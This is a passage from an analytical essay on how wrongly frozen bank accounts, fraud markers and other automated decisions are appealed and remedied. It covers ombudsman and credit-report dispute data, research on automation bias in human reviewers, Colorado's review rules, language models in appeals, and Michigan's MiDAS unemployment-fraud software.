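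The number of complaints also depends on the rules for bringing them. Since April 2025, professional representatives, such as claims companies, have had to pay £250 for each case after their first ten in a year. City AM's *Banks ombudsman complaints slump after Treasury overhaul* reported 47,300 complaints in the last quarter of 2025, down from 68,400 a year earlier. According to the Financial Ombudsman Service, representatives of all kinds, including relatives and friends, brought 45% of cases in the spring of 2025 and 10% a year later. Customers who complain for themselves keep any compensation in full, and some of the complaints that were not brought may have been weak, but the fall is not evidence that banks became more accurate.

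The ombudsman now finishes almost half of its cases within three months. A customer who waits eight weeks for her bank's response and three months for the ombudsman's decision will have had her account frozen for about five months.

### Fraud markers on appeal

In 2022–23, 31% of complaints that mentioned Cifas succeeded, a slightly higher rate than for complaints about closures. In one case, Santander had linked a man's loan application to fraudulent ones elsewhere. When he complained about his marker, the bank told him to bring identification to a branch before it would investigate. He went to the ombudsman instead, and the bank later accepted that his application was genuine. The investigator recommended that Santander remove the marker and pay him £200, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service.

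Not answering a bank's questions often counts against people. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5972798*, HSBC listed a customer over a £13,156 payment that another party had reported as fraudulent, and said he hadn't replied to its questions. The Ombudsman's investigator still recommended removing the marker. In *DRN-6276164*, TSB listed a customer in February 2023, partly because he hadn't responded. He complained in July 2025, saying he had lost his card and a stranger had used it. After almost two and a half years, both sides would probably find it harder to prove what had happened.

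A listing can also end without anybody correcting it. Santander kept a marker against one man after he appealed. The marker later disappeared because Cifas changed how long it keeps records, as the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5827642* explains. This did not clear him, and he said the bank's accusation was still affecting his work and finances.

The ombudsman's figures also leave out disputes settled with the bank. Tim Thomas, a lawyer whose firm handles 40 to 60 disputes over closures and markers a year, told Lipson that he usually has most success dealing with banks directly. Removing one marker still took two years. If banks concede the clearest mistakes to people with lawyers, the ombudsman will see fewer of them, and its uphold rate will understate the share of challenges that succeed.

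### Disputes over credit reports

The FTC avoided the problem of people who never complain by recruiting consumers and helping them check their credit files. In a study it reported to Congress in December 2012, 1,001 Americans checked their reports from the three national credit bureaus. About 26% found and disputed at least one error that might matter to a lender. At least one bureau changed its records for 21% of the participants, and about 5% moved into a better risk category, which could have got them a cheaper loan.

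The FTC study suggests that many correctable errors go undisputed. One in five participants had a report changed after getting help looking for errors, whereas the number of disputes Americans file in a year equals only about 4% of the number of credit users. A changed report isn't always proof of an error, because a bureau must delete information that it can't verify in time. The study is also old, and error rates may have changed since, but few appeals systems have produced evidence as informative.

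In 2015 the FTC followed up with 121 participants whose disputes had not been fully resolved in their favour. About 70% still believed that at least some of the disputed information was wrong, while the rest now accepted it. Some of those who still disagreed were probably mistaken, but a bureau that counted all 121 disputes as settled would have missed their disagreement.

An error can survive a dispute partly because of how credit bureaus handle complaints. A bureau usually reduces the consumer's complaint to a code and sends it electronically to the company that supplied the information, which compares the code with its own records. If a phone company has wrongly recorded someone else's contract under the consumer's name, it will confirm the error because it is checking the same faulty records that produced it.

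In January 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sued Experian, one of the three major US credit bureaus, alleging that its investigations of consumer disputes were a sham. The agency accused Experian of failing to pass on relevant documents, accepting implausible answers from the companies that supplied the data, and letting deleted errors back into people's files. Experian said the suit had no merit. The allegations describe plausible ways for a dispute to fail, but they don't establish how common those failures are.

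### Appeals against online platforms

Users in the European Union can take some disputes with online platforms to certified bodies outside the courts. The European Commission reported that, in the first half of 2025, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes involving Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. Their rulings aren't binding, so a platform can keep its original decision even when the user wins.

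A reversal doesn't always mean that someone examined the evidence and found a mistake. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the certified bodies, can decide for the user by default when a platform doesn't supply the disputed content. This sensibly stops platforms from winning by not responding, but it makes the overturn rate a poor measure of the accuracy of platforms' decisions.

These disputes mostly concern posts and social media accounts, so the 52% shouldn't be applied to people who sell for a living. Judging whether a post broke a rule also differs from judging whether a trader sold counterfeits. A separate 2019 EU regulation for business users requires marketplaces to give reasons for suspending a seller and usually to give 30 days' notice before ending the relationship. Marketplaces must also run an internal complaints system unless they are small. To learn how well those systems work, a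 regulator would need their overturn rates for suspended sellers, the stock and income those sellers lost while waiting, and a sample of unchallenged suspensions.

### Evidence and success in 168 legal cases

Stewart, who proposed letting people test the system that judged them, also looked for a connection between access to evidence and success in legal challenges. He collected 168 cases from 2012 to 2025 about algorithmic decisions in credit and insurance, employment, housing, healthcare, criminal justice, public benefits and online platforms. He counted a case as successful if it led to a judgment for the person challenging the decision, a court order, an official finding against the defendant, or a settlement of at least $50,000.

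| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Still open | Success rate in resolved cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 | 97% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 | 9% |

People with at least some access won 101 of 109 resolved cases, while those with none won 1 of 11. All six failures with full access involved platforms protected by an American law that limits their liability for users' content, so the law didn't recognise the claims, whatever the evidence.

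The only success without access involved mass lockouts by California's unemployment department, which many Bank of America customers also had to call. Public anger and pressure from legislators ended the lockouts, but an individual with a mistakenly frozen account can't count on that.

Selection could explain this striking difference, so it doesn't show that giving people evidence makes them win. Stewart lists several ways this could happen. Lawyers may refuse cases they can't prove, so those cases never appear. People who get the evidence and find nothing wrong may drop their claims. Defendants may settle to avoid embarrassing disclosures, whatever the merits. Judges may be more willing to order disclosure in cases that already look strong and might have won anyway.

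The last effect could be large. Suppose there are 100 strong claims, which win 95% of the time, and 100 weak ones, which win 10% of the time. Courts grant access in 90 of the strong cases and 10 of the weak ones, but access makes no difference to the result. People with access would still win about 87% of the time, compared with about 19% for people without it.

Stewart's coding could also widen the gap. He classified the cases alone. When he recoded 50 of them two weeks later, he gave the same answer on access 94% of the time and on outcome 96%. He was consistent, but another researcher might have classified the cases differently. In borderline cases, he recorded partial access if the plaintiffs could make a specific, testable claim about the system and no access if their claims remained general, but plaintiffs with specific claims probably had stronger cases anyway.

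The number of cases without access is also very small, and Stewart's tables disagree on how many of them were resolved, with 11 in one and 13 in others. More importantly, 17 of the 28 are still open. If all of those succeeded and every open case with access failed, the success rates would be 64% without access and 72% with it. That outcome is very unlikely, but it shows how much the comparison depends on unfinished cases.

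The quality of the explanation made little difference in Stewart's data. People with access won 94% of the time whether they had received a detailed explanation or none. All four people who had detailed explanations but no access lost. This fits his view that reasons alone aren't enough, though four cases are too few to prove it.

His argument for access would be reasonable even if access changed few results. He thinks a claim should fail because the evidence is against it, not because the claimant never saw the evidence. The people who now lack access are mostly those with the fewest resources. Government agencies had access in all 34 of their resolved cases, while people with ordinary private lawyers or no lawyer had it in 23 of 32. These cases were all serious enough to reach a court or regulator, so most bank customers with a £200 dispute would never have appeared in the sample.

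### How well people check a computer's decision

Appeals usually go to a human reviewer, who may see the computer's decision before judging the case. Automation bias, the tendency to defer to a computer's output, can then lead the reviewer to repeat the original mistake.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong. All the radiologists did well when the suggestion was right, but much worse when it was wrong.

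| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the misleading cases right. Reviewing a frozen account differs from the task in the experiment, and an appeal gives the reviewer a reason to expect a mistake. Still, the experiment shows that expertise alone won't make someone an independent check.

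Staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better. They used a risk score to help decide which reports of possible child abuse to investigate, and a technical fault gave some families the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that the staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to overrule it. They had information besides the score, including what the caller had told them. A bank reviewer with the upholsterer's receipts would be in a similar position, but one who sees only the risk report would not.

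*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a broader review of 106 experiments, similarly found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to help when people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. This suggests that human review of appeals is more promising where reviewers can learn information the model didn't have than where they reassess the same ten features.

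The order in which reviewers work may also matter. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested designs that made people think before relying on AI, for instance by having them commit to an answer before seeing its suggestion. People followed wrong advice less often with these designs than when the advice came with only an explanation, but they liked the designs less. A bank could have its reviewer read the customer's evidence and record a provisional decision before seeing the score.

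Ben Green argues that laws rely on human oversight too readily. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and set out an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Many policies permit risky algorithms on condition that a person oversees them.
2. The evidence suggests that people can't reliably do what these policies ask of them.
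3. Oversight therefore gives false reassurance and makes it easier to adopt faulty algorithms.
4. It also shifts blame from the institution that chose the algorithm to the employee who failed to correct it.
5. An institution should therefore have to justify using the algorithm, and show evidence that its form of oversight works, before it goes ahead.

The second premise is the most open to dispute. The Allegheny staff did catch errors, and reviewers with new evidence have an advantage over people who only monitor a system. But these are reasons to test a particular review process, as Green asks. His argument is strongest against a bank that defends a poor model by saying that customers can appeal.

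### Colorado's test for a meaningful reviewer

Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions tries to define what a reviewer needs. According to the Colorado General Assembly, the reviewer must:

- have authority to approve, change or overrule the decision
- consider relevant primary evidence that is available
- have training in how to conduct the review
- not default to the system's output
- have enough information to understand the output's purpose, its limitations, the categories of data behind it and the main factors that produced it.

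The experiments support the requirement to consider primary evidence. They give less support to training on its own. Forbidding reviewers to default to the system's output may achieve little, because people often don't notice they are doing it. The law also doesn't specify how much time a reviewer should have, and a reviewer with full authority but only three minutes per case will probably agree with the system.

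In August the Colorado Attorney General (2026) published draft rules that went further. Where feasible, the reviewer would have to be someone other than the original decision-maker or that person's subordinates. Senior managers would not be allowed to steer the reviewer, and the firm would have to protect reviewers from retaliation. This protection could counter the fear of blame that makes bank investigators reluctant to clear customers.

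The draft also distinguished between two ways to repeat a decision. If the system malfunctioned, the firm might correct it and run the case again. If the system lacked an important fact, rerunning it would not help, so the reviewer would have to consider the new evidence directly. In the draft's example, a tenant's record lists violations of her rental agreement but not the investigations that cleared her. Rerunning the system also would not help if a lender had ignored the upholsterer's signed hotel orders.

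The law requires a review only when one is commercially reasonable. Under the draft rules, firms would weigh the harm and how reversible it is, the value of looking at the evidence, the cost of a review, and their own size. American courts weigh the costs and benefits of a hearing in much the same way. The firm would have to prove that providing a review was unreasonable. The rules would presume that providing one was reasonable if the decision severely and irreversibly denied someone a basic human need.

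The draft's claim that a full reversal "indicates that human review was meaningful" rests on a mistake. Suppose two reviewers each handle 1,000 appeals, 200 of which concern mistaken decisions. One is careful, and the other reverses 18% of cases at random.

| | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken decisions reversed | 140 | 36 |
| Correct decisions reversed | 40 | 144 |
| Total reversals | 180 | 180 |

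Both reviewers overturn 18% of decisions, but the careful one corrects almost four times as many mistakes. An operator could tell them apart by mixing in old cases whose correct answers it has already established, then counting how many mistakes each reviewer caught and how many correct decisions each overturned.

The attorney general revised the draft in October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the section on human review was still more prescriptive than the law. He also criticised a separate rule that presumes a system influenced a decision whenever the decision-maker has reviewed its output and reaches a result consistent with it. He argued that this confuses correlation with causation, because a trained person could agree with the system for independent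 reasons.

A reviewer who agrees with an AI system hasn't necessarily deferred to it. But an outsider can't easily tell whether the review was independent, and the firm has the records. The revised rule lets a firm rebut the presumption, for example by showing that someone independently reviewed substantial information. Putting that burden on firms seems fair, provided they have to produce evidence of what the reviewer did. The privacy group EPIC, however, told the attorney general that many of the draft rules would let firms keep avoiding responsibility.

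Colorado's final rules are due before 1 January 2027, according to the state Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. California's rules take effect on that date and treat human involvement differently. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that a system falls outside California's rules if a person knows how to interpret its output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. A firm can therefore avoid the rules by adding such a person at the start. If regulators don't check how that person works, it may be cheaper for the firm to add someone who agrees with every output.

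Because of the exemptions for fraud checks and banking data, neither state's test will help most people with frozen accounts.

### Language models in the appeals process

Language models can help people write better appeals. In *The Adoption and Efficacy of Large Language Models*, Shin, Kim and Shin analysed more than 1 million complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from 2015 to 2024. Complaints that appeared to be written with a language model were more likely to win some relief from the firm. People who use these tools may differ from other complainants in other ways, so the researchers also ran experiments. The results suggested that clearer and more persuasive writing was part of the cause.

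Customers who write badly have long been at an unfair disadvantage against those who have the same receipts but write well. A model could reduce this unfairness by helping weaker writers put their evidence in order. But the finding also raises a concern, because it suggests that firms respond to style as well as facts, and fraudsters can use the same tools. If polished letters persuade reviewers to release more accounts, both honest and fraudulent, the overturn rate will rise without the reviews becoming more accurate.

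Using a model as the reviewer raises different problems. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that researchers had earlier given to 31 American federal judges, varying how sympathetic the defendant was and whether precedent supported the conviction. GPT-4o followed precedent, and the defendant's portrayal had little effect on its decisions, whereas the judges had done roughly the opposite. A reviewer that behaved like GPT-4o might treat customers more consistently, but it might also stick to a rule when someone's unusual circumstances justify an exception. GPT-4o was released in 2024, and newer models may behave differently.

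A bank should also avoid using closely related models to compile the case against a customer and to judge the appeal. Kim and colleagues found in tests that language models from the same company tend to make the same mistakes. If related models handle the upholsterer's case and her appeal, both may misread her deposits in the same way.

The Colorado Attorney General would have barred automated decision-making technology from assisting a human review. But the underlying law's definition of that technology excludes tools that a person uses solely to summarise or organise information for human review. A bank might therefore argue that the ban doesn't cover an agent that condenses a 40-page appeal into one paragraph. If the agent left out receipts that mattered to the appeal, the reviewer could miss them while meeting every other requirement. A safer rule would let the agent prepare a summary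 but require the reviewer to open the customer's original evidence.

### Correcting the decision and feeling fairly treated

People may value an appeal even when it doesn't change the result. In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (Lind, Kanfer and Earley, 1990), an experimenter set work targets for students. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter decided, some could give it only after hearing that the decision was final, and others had no say. Those who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterward still rated it fairer than those who never spoke did.

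In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) showed 267 people imaginary loan decisions by an automated system. They varied whether the applicant got an explanation, whether a human oversaw the system and whether the applicant could contest the result. Being able to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer, and explanations made people feel better informed, but there was no evidence that human oversight made a difference. Participants hadn't lost any money, so people with a frozen account might respond differently, but the result suggests that a firm can't earn trust just by announcing that a human is involved.

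Feeling heard is a benefit, especially for someone whose bank has treated her as a suspected criminal. But it can mislead a firm that judges its appeals by customer satisfaction, because a sympathetic phone call can raise satisfaction without correcting any mistakes. The bank should survey people who lost their appeals separately from those who won, and check its reviewers' accuracy on cases with known answers.

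## Restoring access and repairing harm

Unfreezing an account does not reverse the harm done in the meantime. Suppose the upholsterer's bank freezes her business account for six weeks, then reads her receipts and accepts that her cash deposits were honest. By then she has missed the rent on her workshop, the hotel chain has given its order to somebody else, and her credit file shows a late loan repayment. The bank also reported her to a shared fraud list, and other firms may have acted on the entry.

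A full remedy could have five parts:

- access during the dispute, so that she can pay for necessities while the bank investigates
- restoration of the account, or at least of the money in it, once the bank clears her
- correction of every copy of the accusation, including those at other firms
- compensation for losses that nobody can reverse, such as the hotel order
- repair of the system, so that her next cash deposit doesn't set off another freeze.

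Access during a dispute can prevent losses that compensation would only partly cover. The Daily Hodl (2025), a news site, reported that Bank of America froze the business account of a woman named Torres after she deposited two cheques from the US Treasury. She said the tax authority had confirmed to the bank that the cheques were genuine, but she still had to borrow from relatives and use her child's college fund to keep the business going. If she is right, the bank could have held only the two cheques and let her use the rest of her money.

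### The least restrictive measure

The least restrictive measure is the narrowest step that would still prevent the fraud a bank has reason to fear. The CFPB applied this idea in its December 2022 order against Wells Fargo. From at least 2011 until October 2016, Wells Fargo typically froze a customer's whole account, and any others the customer held there, when it believed a deposit was fraudulent. According to the CFPB, more than a million customers lost access to their money for at least two weeks on average, until the bank closed the accounts and returned the balances. Wells Fargo neither admitted nor denied the findings.

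In its press release, the agency blamed "a faulty automated filter", but according to the order, the filter picked out accounts for employees to review. Involving employees evidently didn't prevent the freezes. The order gives no error rate, and some of the deposits were presumably fraudulent, so we can't assume all million customers were innocent.

The CFPB's objection holds even when the bank's suspicion was correct. Under American law, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and its benefits don't outweigh that harm. If holding one suspect cheque prevents as much fraud as freezing three accounts, the freeze does more harm to the customer with no added benefit.

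The order requires Wells Fargo to hold the suspect deposit, or use another restraint short of a full freeze, when that is reasonable and "sufficient to prevent further fraud". The bank can still block all withdrawals where that is reasonable, so it keeps a good deal of discretion. It was also providing more than $160 million to the affected customers, or roughly $160 each, which might cover some late fees but would not make up for a lost tenancy.

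The same idea suggests graduated measures, each needing stronger evidence than the one before. The standards below are a proposal, not a statement of the law.

| Step | What the customer loses | Evidence it should need |
|---|---|---|
| Hold one payment | That payment, for a short time | A model's alert, until the customer has had a chance to confirm |
| Hold a disputed sum | Use of that sum | A specific reason to think this money is stolen, such as a victim's report |
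| Limit outgoing payments | Large transfers and new payees | Signs that a thief controls the account or that more stolen money will arrive |
| Freeze the account | Use of all the money | Evidence that narrower steps would fail, which a member of staff has checked |
| Close the account | The relationship | Facts about the customer's own conduct, after she has had a chance to answer them |

A bank can apply the usual break-even rule by comparing each restriction with the next milder one. Suppose the upholsterer has £3,000 in her account, including a £500 deposit that may be stolen. If she is honest, holding the £500 costs her £20, while freezing the whole account costs her £600. If no further fraud is likely, the freeze prevents nothing more than the hold does, so it is unjustified even if the bank is 99% sure the deposit is stolen. If the freeze would also stop another £1,000 of stolen money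 from passing through, it is worth the extra £580 of harm once the chance of fraud exceeds 580 / (580 + 1,000), or about 37%. The bank therefore needs evidence about whether further fraud is likely, as well as about the deposit.

The longer a measure lasts, the more evidence it should require. In a New Zealand case, a client paid $10,000 into a man's account for work by the man's daughter. The client then fell out with her and told his own bank that somebody else had made the payment. The father's bank froze the money and kept it frozen after hearing that the client meant to complain to the police. The Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Bank froze funds out of misplaced obligation to sender* (2022) criticizes the bank in its title. The client's report was a fair reason to hold the money for a few days, but a longer hold should have required more than his word, because a client who regrets paying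 has a motive to deny having paid.

### Releasing money before the dispute is over

Kyle Horn, a San Diego precious-metals dealer, says the closure of his Bank of America account almost ruined his business. After 18 months, he is still waiting for about $50,000 from the account. His lawsuit seeks both his money and protections for other customers, Place reported in October 2026.

That is one side of a lawsuit, and the bank may have grounds for suspicion that it can't disclose. Gold is easy to move and resell, so banks have reason to watch dealers closely. Missing a crime can also be expensive for a bank. *Lawsuit claims Bank of America buried $5B in suspicious transactions* (Romero, 2026) reports that regulators imposed more than $1.21 billion in penalties on Bank of America after uncovering billions of dollars in suspicious transactions that it had not reported.

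Those penalties make caution understandable but are a weak argument for an 18-month hold. An American bank can report a suspicious customer without keeping the customer's money, unless a court order, sanctions or another legal restriction applies. A bank that still wants to hold $50,000 after 18 months should be able to justify the hold to a court.

The better argument for holding money is that a thief won't return it once it's released. In another case from The Daily Hodl (2025), scammers wired almost all the money in a woman's current account to an account at JPMorgan Chase. They withdrew $13,000 in cash before the bank froze the other $43,000. If Chase had released the $43,000 as soon as the holder of that account complained, the woman would probably have lost it too. But about four months later, Chase hadn't returned it to her, and she didn't know whether she could pay her rent. A slow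 investigation can hurt the victim of a fraud as well as a wrongly suspected account holder.

Letting the holder of a frozen account withdraw a limited amount for living costs is a partial remedy. Suppose the limit is £150 a week and the freeze lasts four weeks, so a criminal could take £600. If 8% of frozen accounts belong to criminals, the expected loss is £48 per account. The allowance is then worth having if it spares each honest customer more than about £52 of harm, and a single missed rent payment could easily do more harm than that. If 90% of the accounts belong to criminals, the allowance would have to spare each honest customer more than £5,400 of harm. An allowance therefore makes most sense where the evidence of crime is weak.

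Cash allowances have other problems. A gang with 100 frozen accounts could collect £60,000. If a thief has taken over the upholsterer's account, the thief may request the allowance, so the bank would first have to verify the identity of whoever asks. The allowance is also too small to help her pay her fabric supplier, at £150 a week.

The bank could reduce the first two risks by paying her landlord and regular suppliers directly, if she was already paying them before the suspicion arose. When British courts freeze an account under proceeds-of-crime law, they can make such exceptions so that the person can meet living expenses or carry on a trade. A bank that freezes an account on its own suspicion, without a court order, has less justification than a court for refusing them.

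The allowance should come first from money that nobody disputes. If the whole balance may belong to a fraud victim, paying the account holder's rent from it could spend the victim's money. The bank could instead lend the account holder a small sum and take the loss if she turns out to be a criminal. That would be expensive if criminals learned to exploit it, but it would give the bank a reason to finish its investigation quickly.

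### The right to a basic account

Someone who can't get her old account back may be able to open a basic one. A 2014 EU directive gives consumers who live legally in the EU a right to a basic payment account that allows deposits, cash withdrawals, direct debits, card payments and transfers. Banks don't have to offer an overdraft with it, and they can close it only for a limited set of reasons. Britain kept a similar right after leaving the EU.

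AlgorithmWatch describes another fallback, in which the central bank chooses a bank and makes it open an account. France has such a procedure and extends it to businesses, but member states organise the right to an account in different ways.

The right is weakest for people whose banks suspect them of money laundering, because a bank must refuse a basic account if opening it would break the money-laundering rules. A customer wrongly suspected by one bank may therefore face the same suspicion at the next. The directive also protects only consumers, so it wouldn't entitle the upholsterer to a business account. A new account wouldn't release the money frozen in her old one, but she could receive her next payment there if the new bank accepted her quickly.

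### Correcting copies, and who can sue over a false listing

Once a bank accepts that it accused someone wrongly, it has to correct the record wherever it sent the accusation, because other firms may have relied on it or filed entries of their own. The GDPR requires a firm that corrects or erases personal data to tell everyone it disclosed the data to, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. An American credit bureau that deletes an item from a consumer's report has to notify recent recipients of the report if the consumer asks. Neither rule requires a lender to reconsider a loan it refused because of the error, so the applicant would have to apply again.

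Compensation can depend on proving that someone read the false record. A car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez after seeing his credit report from TransUnion, one of the three big American credit bureaus. The report flagged him as a "potential match" for a name on the Treasury Department's list of people Americans may not do business with, such as terrorists and drug traffickers. TransUnion had compared only first and last names, according to the law firm Severson. It removed the alert after litigation began, according to the legal research site Midpage.

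Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people whose TransUnion files contained alerts like his. In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court held that people can claim damages in federal court only if they have suffered concrete harm. TransUnion had sent misleading reports about 1,853 of the 8,185 to other businesses during the seven months that the case covered, and those people could sue over its failure to use reasonable procedures. The other 6,332 could not, because their alerts had stayed in TransUnion's internal files and the risk that a business might see them later wasn't enough.

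Four justices dissented. According to the Federalist Society, Justice Thomas argued that violating a person's private legal right had historically been enough to let them sue. The majority's rule spares a company from paying thousands of people whom its mistake never affected. But it also means a bureau can keep a false terrorism alert in someone's file and owe them no damages in federal court until another firm sees the alert.

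Under this rule, a person on a shared fraud list may be unable to prove a real harm if the list doesn't record which firms looked at her entry, or if no one tells her which firms did. The ruling doesn't bind state courts on who may sue. The majority also accepted that someone facing an imminent and substantial risk of harm might still seek an order to prevent it.

### Michigan's unemployment-fraud system

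Banks rarely review decisions that nobody appealed. Michigan's unemployment agency did, after it used software called MiDAS to accuse people of benefit fraud between October 2013 and August 2015. The agency had demanded repayment with penalties and interest, and had taken money from people's wages and tax refunds.

In December 2014 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency told Grant Bauserman that he owed $19,910. He protested in time, but the agency seized his tax refund the following June, before resolving his protest. In September 2015 it accepted that he had been entitled to his benefits, and it later returned the money. Another claimant, Teddy Broe, said he had missed the agency's messages because it sent them to an online account he no longer used. The Michigan Supreme Court describes both cases in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022).

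The agency eventually reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that people had not appealed. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results:

| How the agency had decided | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

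Together, that is about 44,000 reversals, or 70% of the cases. The often-quoted 93% error rate comes from an earlier review, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), that covered only some of the cases. People had appealed another 4,955 findings, only about 7% of the total, so a system that relied on appeals would have left most false accusations in place.

When the agency reversed a case, it withdrew the accusation of fraud, but in most of these cases the person had still received benefits they weren't due, without intending to cheat. According to Michigan Public (2023), the agency says computer errors led to about 40,000 people being wrongly accused.

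After the review, the agency began refunding more than $20.8 million, but for some people the money came too late. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *Jobless Errors Forced Hundreds of Bankruptcies*, summarising a newspaper report, said the false accusations may have driven hundreds of people into bankruptcy, which would make it harder for them to borrow or buy a home long after a refund arrived.

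Compensation took much longer. Bauserman sued in September 2015, and the state fought the case up to the Michigan Supreme Court twice. In 2022 the court held, 4–3, that people could seek damages from the state for a breach of due process because no other adequate remedy existed. The state agreed to pay $20 million that October, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024, according to the State of Michigan's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024).

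Bridge Michigan (2024) reported that about 3,200 people were due to share the $20 million settlement. That averages $6,250 each before any legal fees. Their lawyer said they would all recover more than they had lost, and that those who had suffered a traumatic event would receive substantial extra payments. The group was small partly because a filing deadline limited it to people from whom the agency first took money on or after 9 March 2015, six months before the suit (State of Michigan, 2022). Someone whose wages the agency had seized a month before that cutoff might get a refund but no share of the settlement.

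The agency stopped letting the software decide fraud cases alone in August 2015 and gave those decisions to trained staff. That was an improvement, but investigators had already been involved in the cases with a 44% reversal rate. Partway through reviewing those cases, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2017) found that 72% of the reversals involved averaged wage figures. Employers reported wages by the quarter, so averaging could make someone appear to have earned money in weeks when they had no work. An investigator who checks a claim against the same averaged figures may well repeat the mistake. Whether software or staff made the final decision, the agency needed to find out what people had earned in the weeks they claimed benefits.
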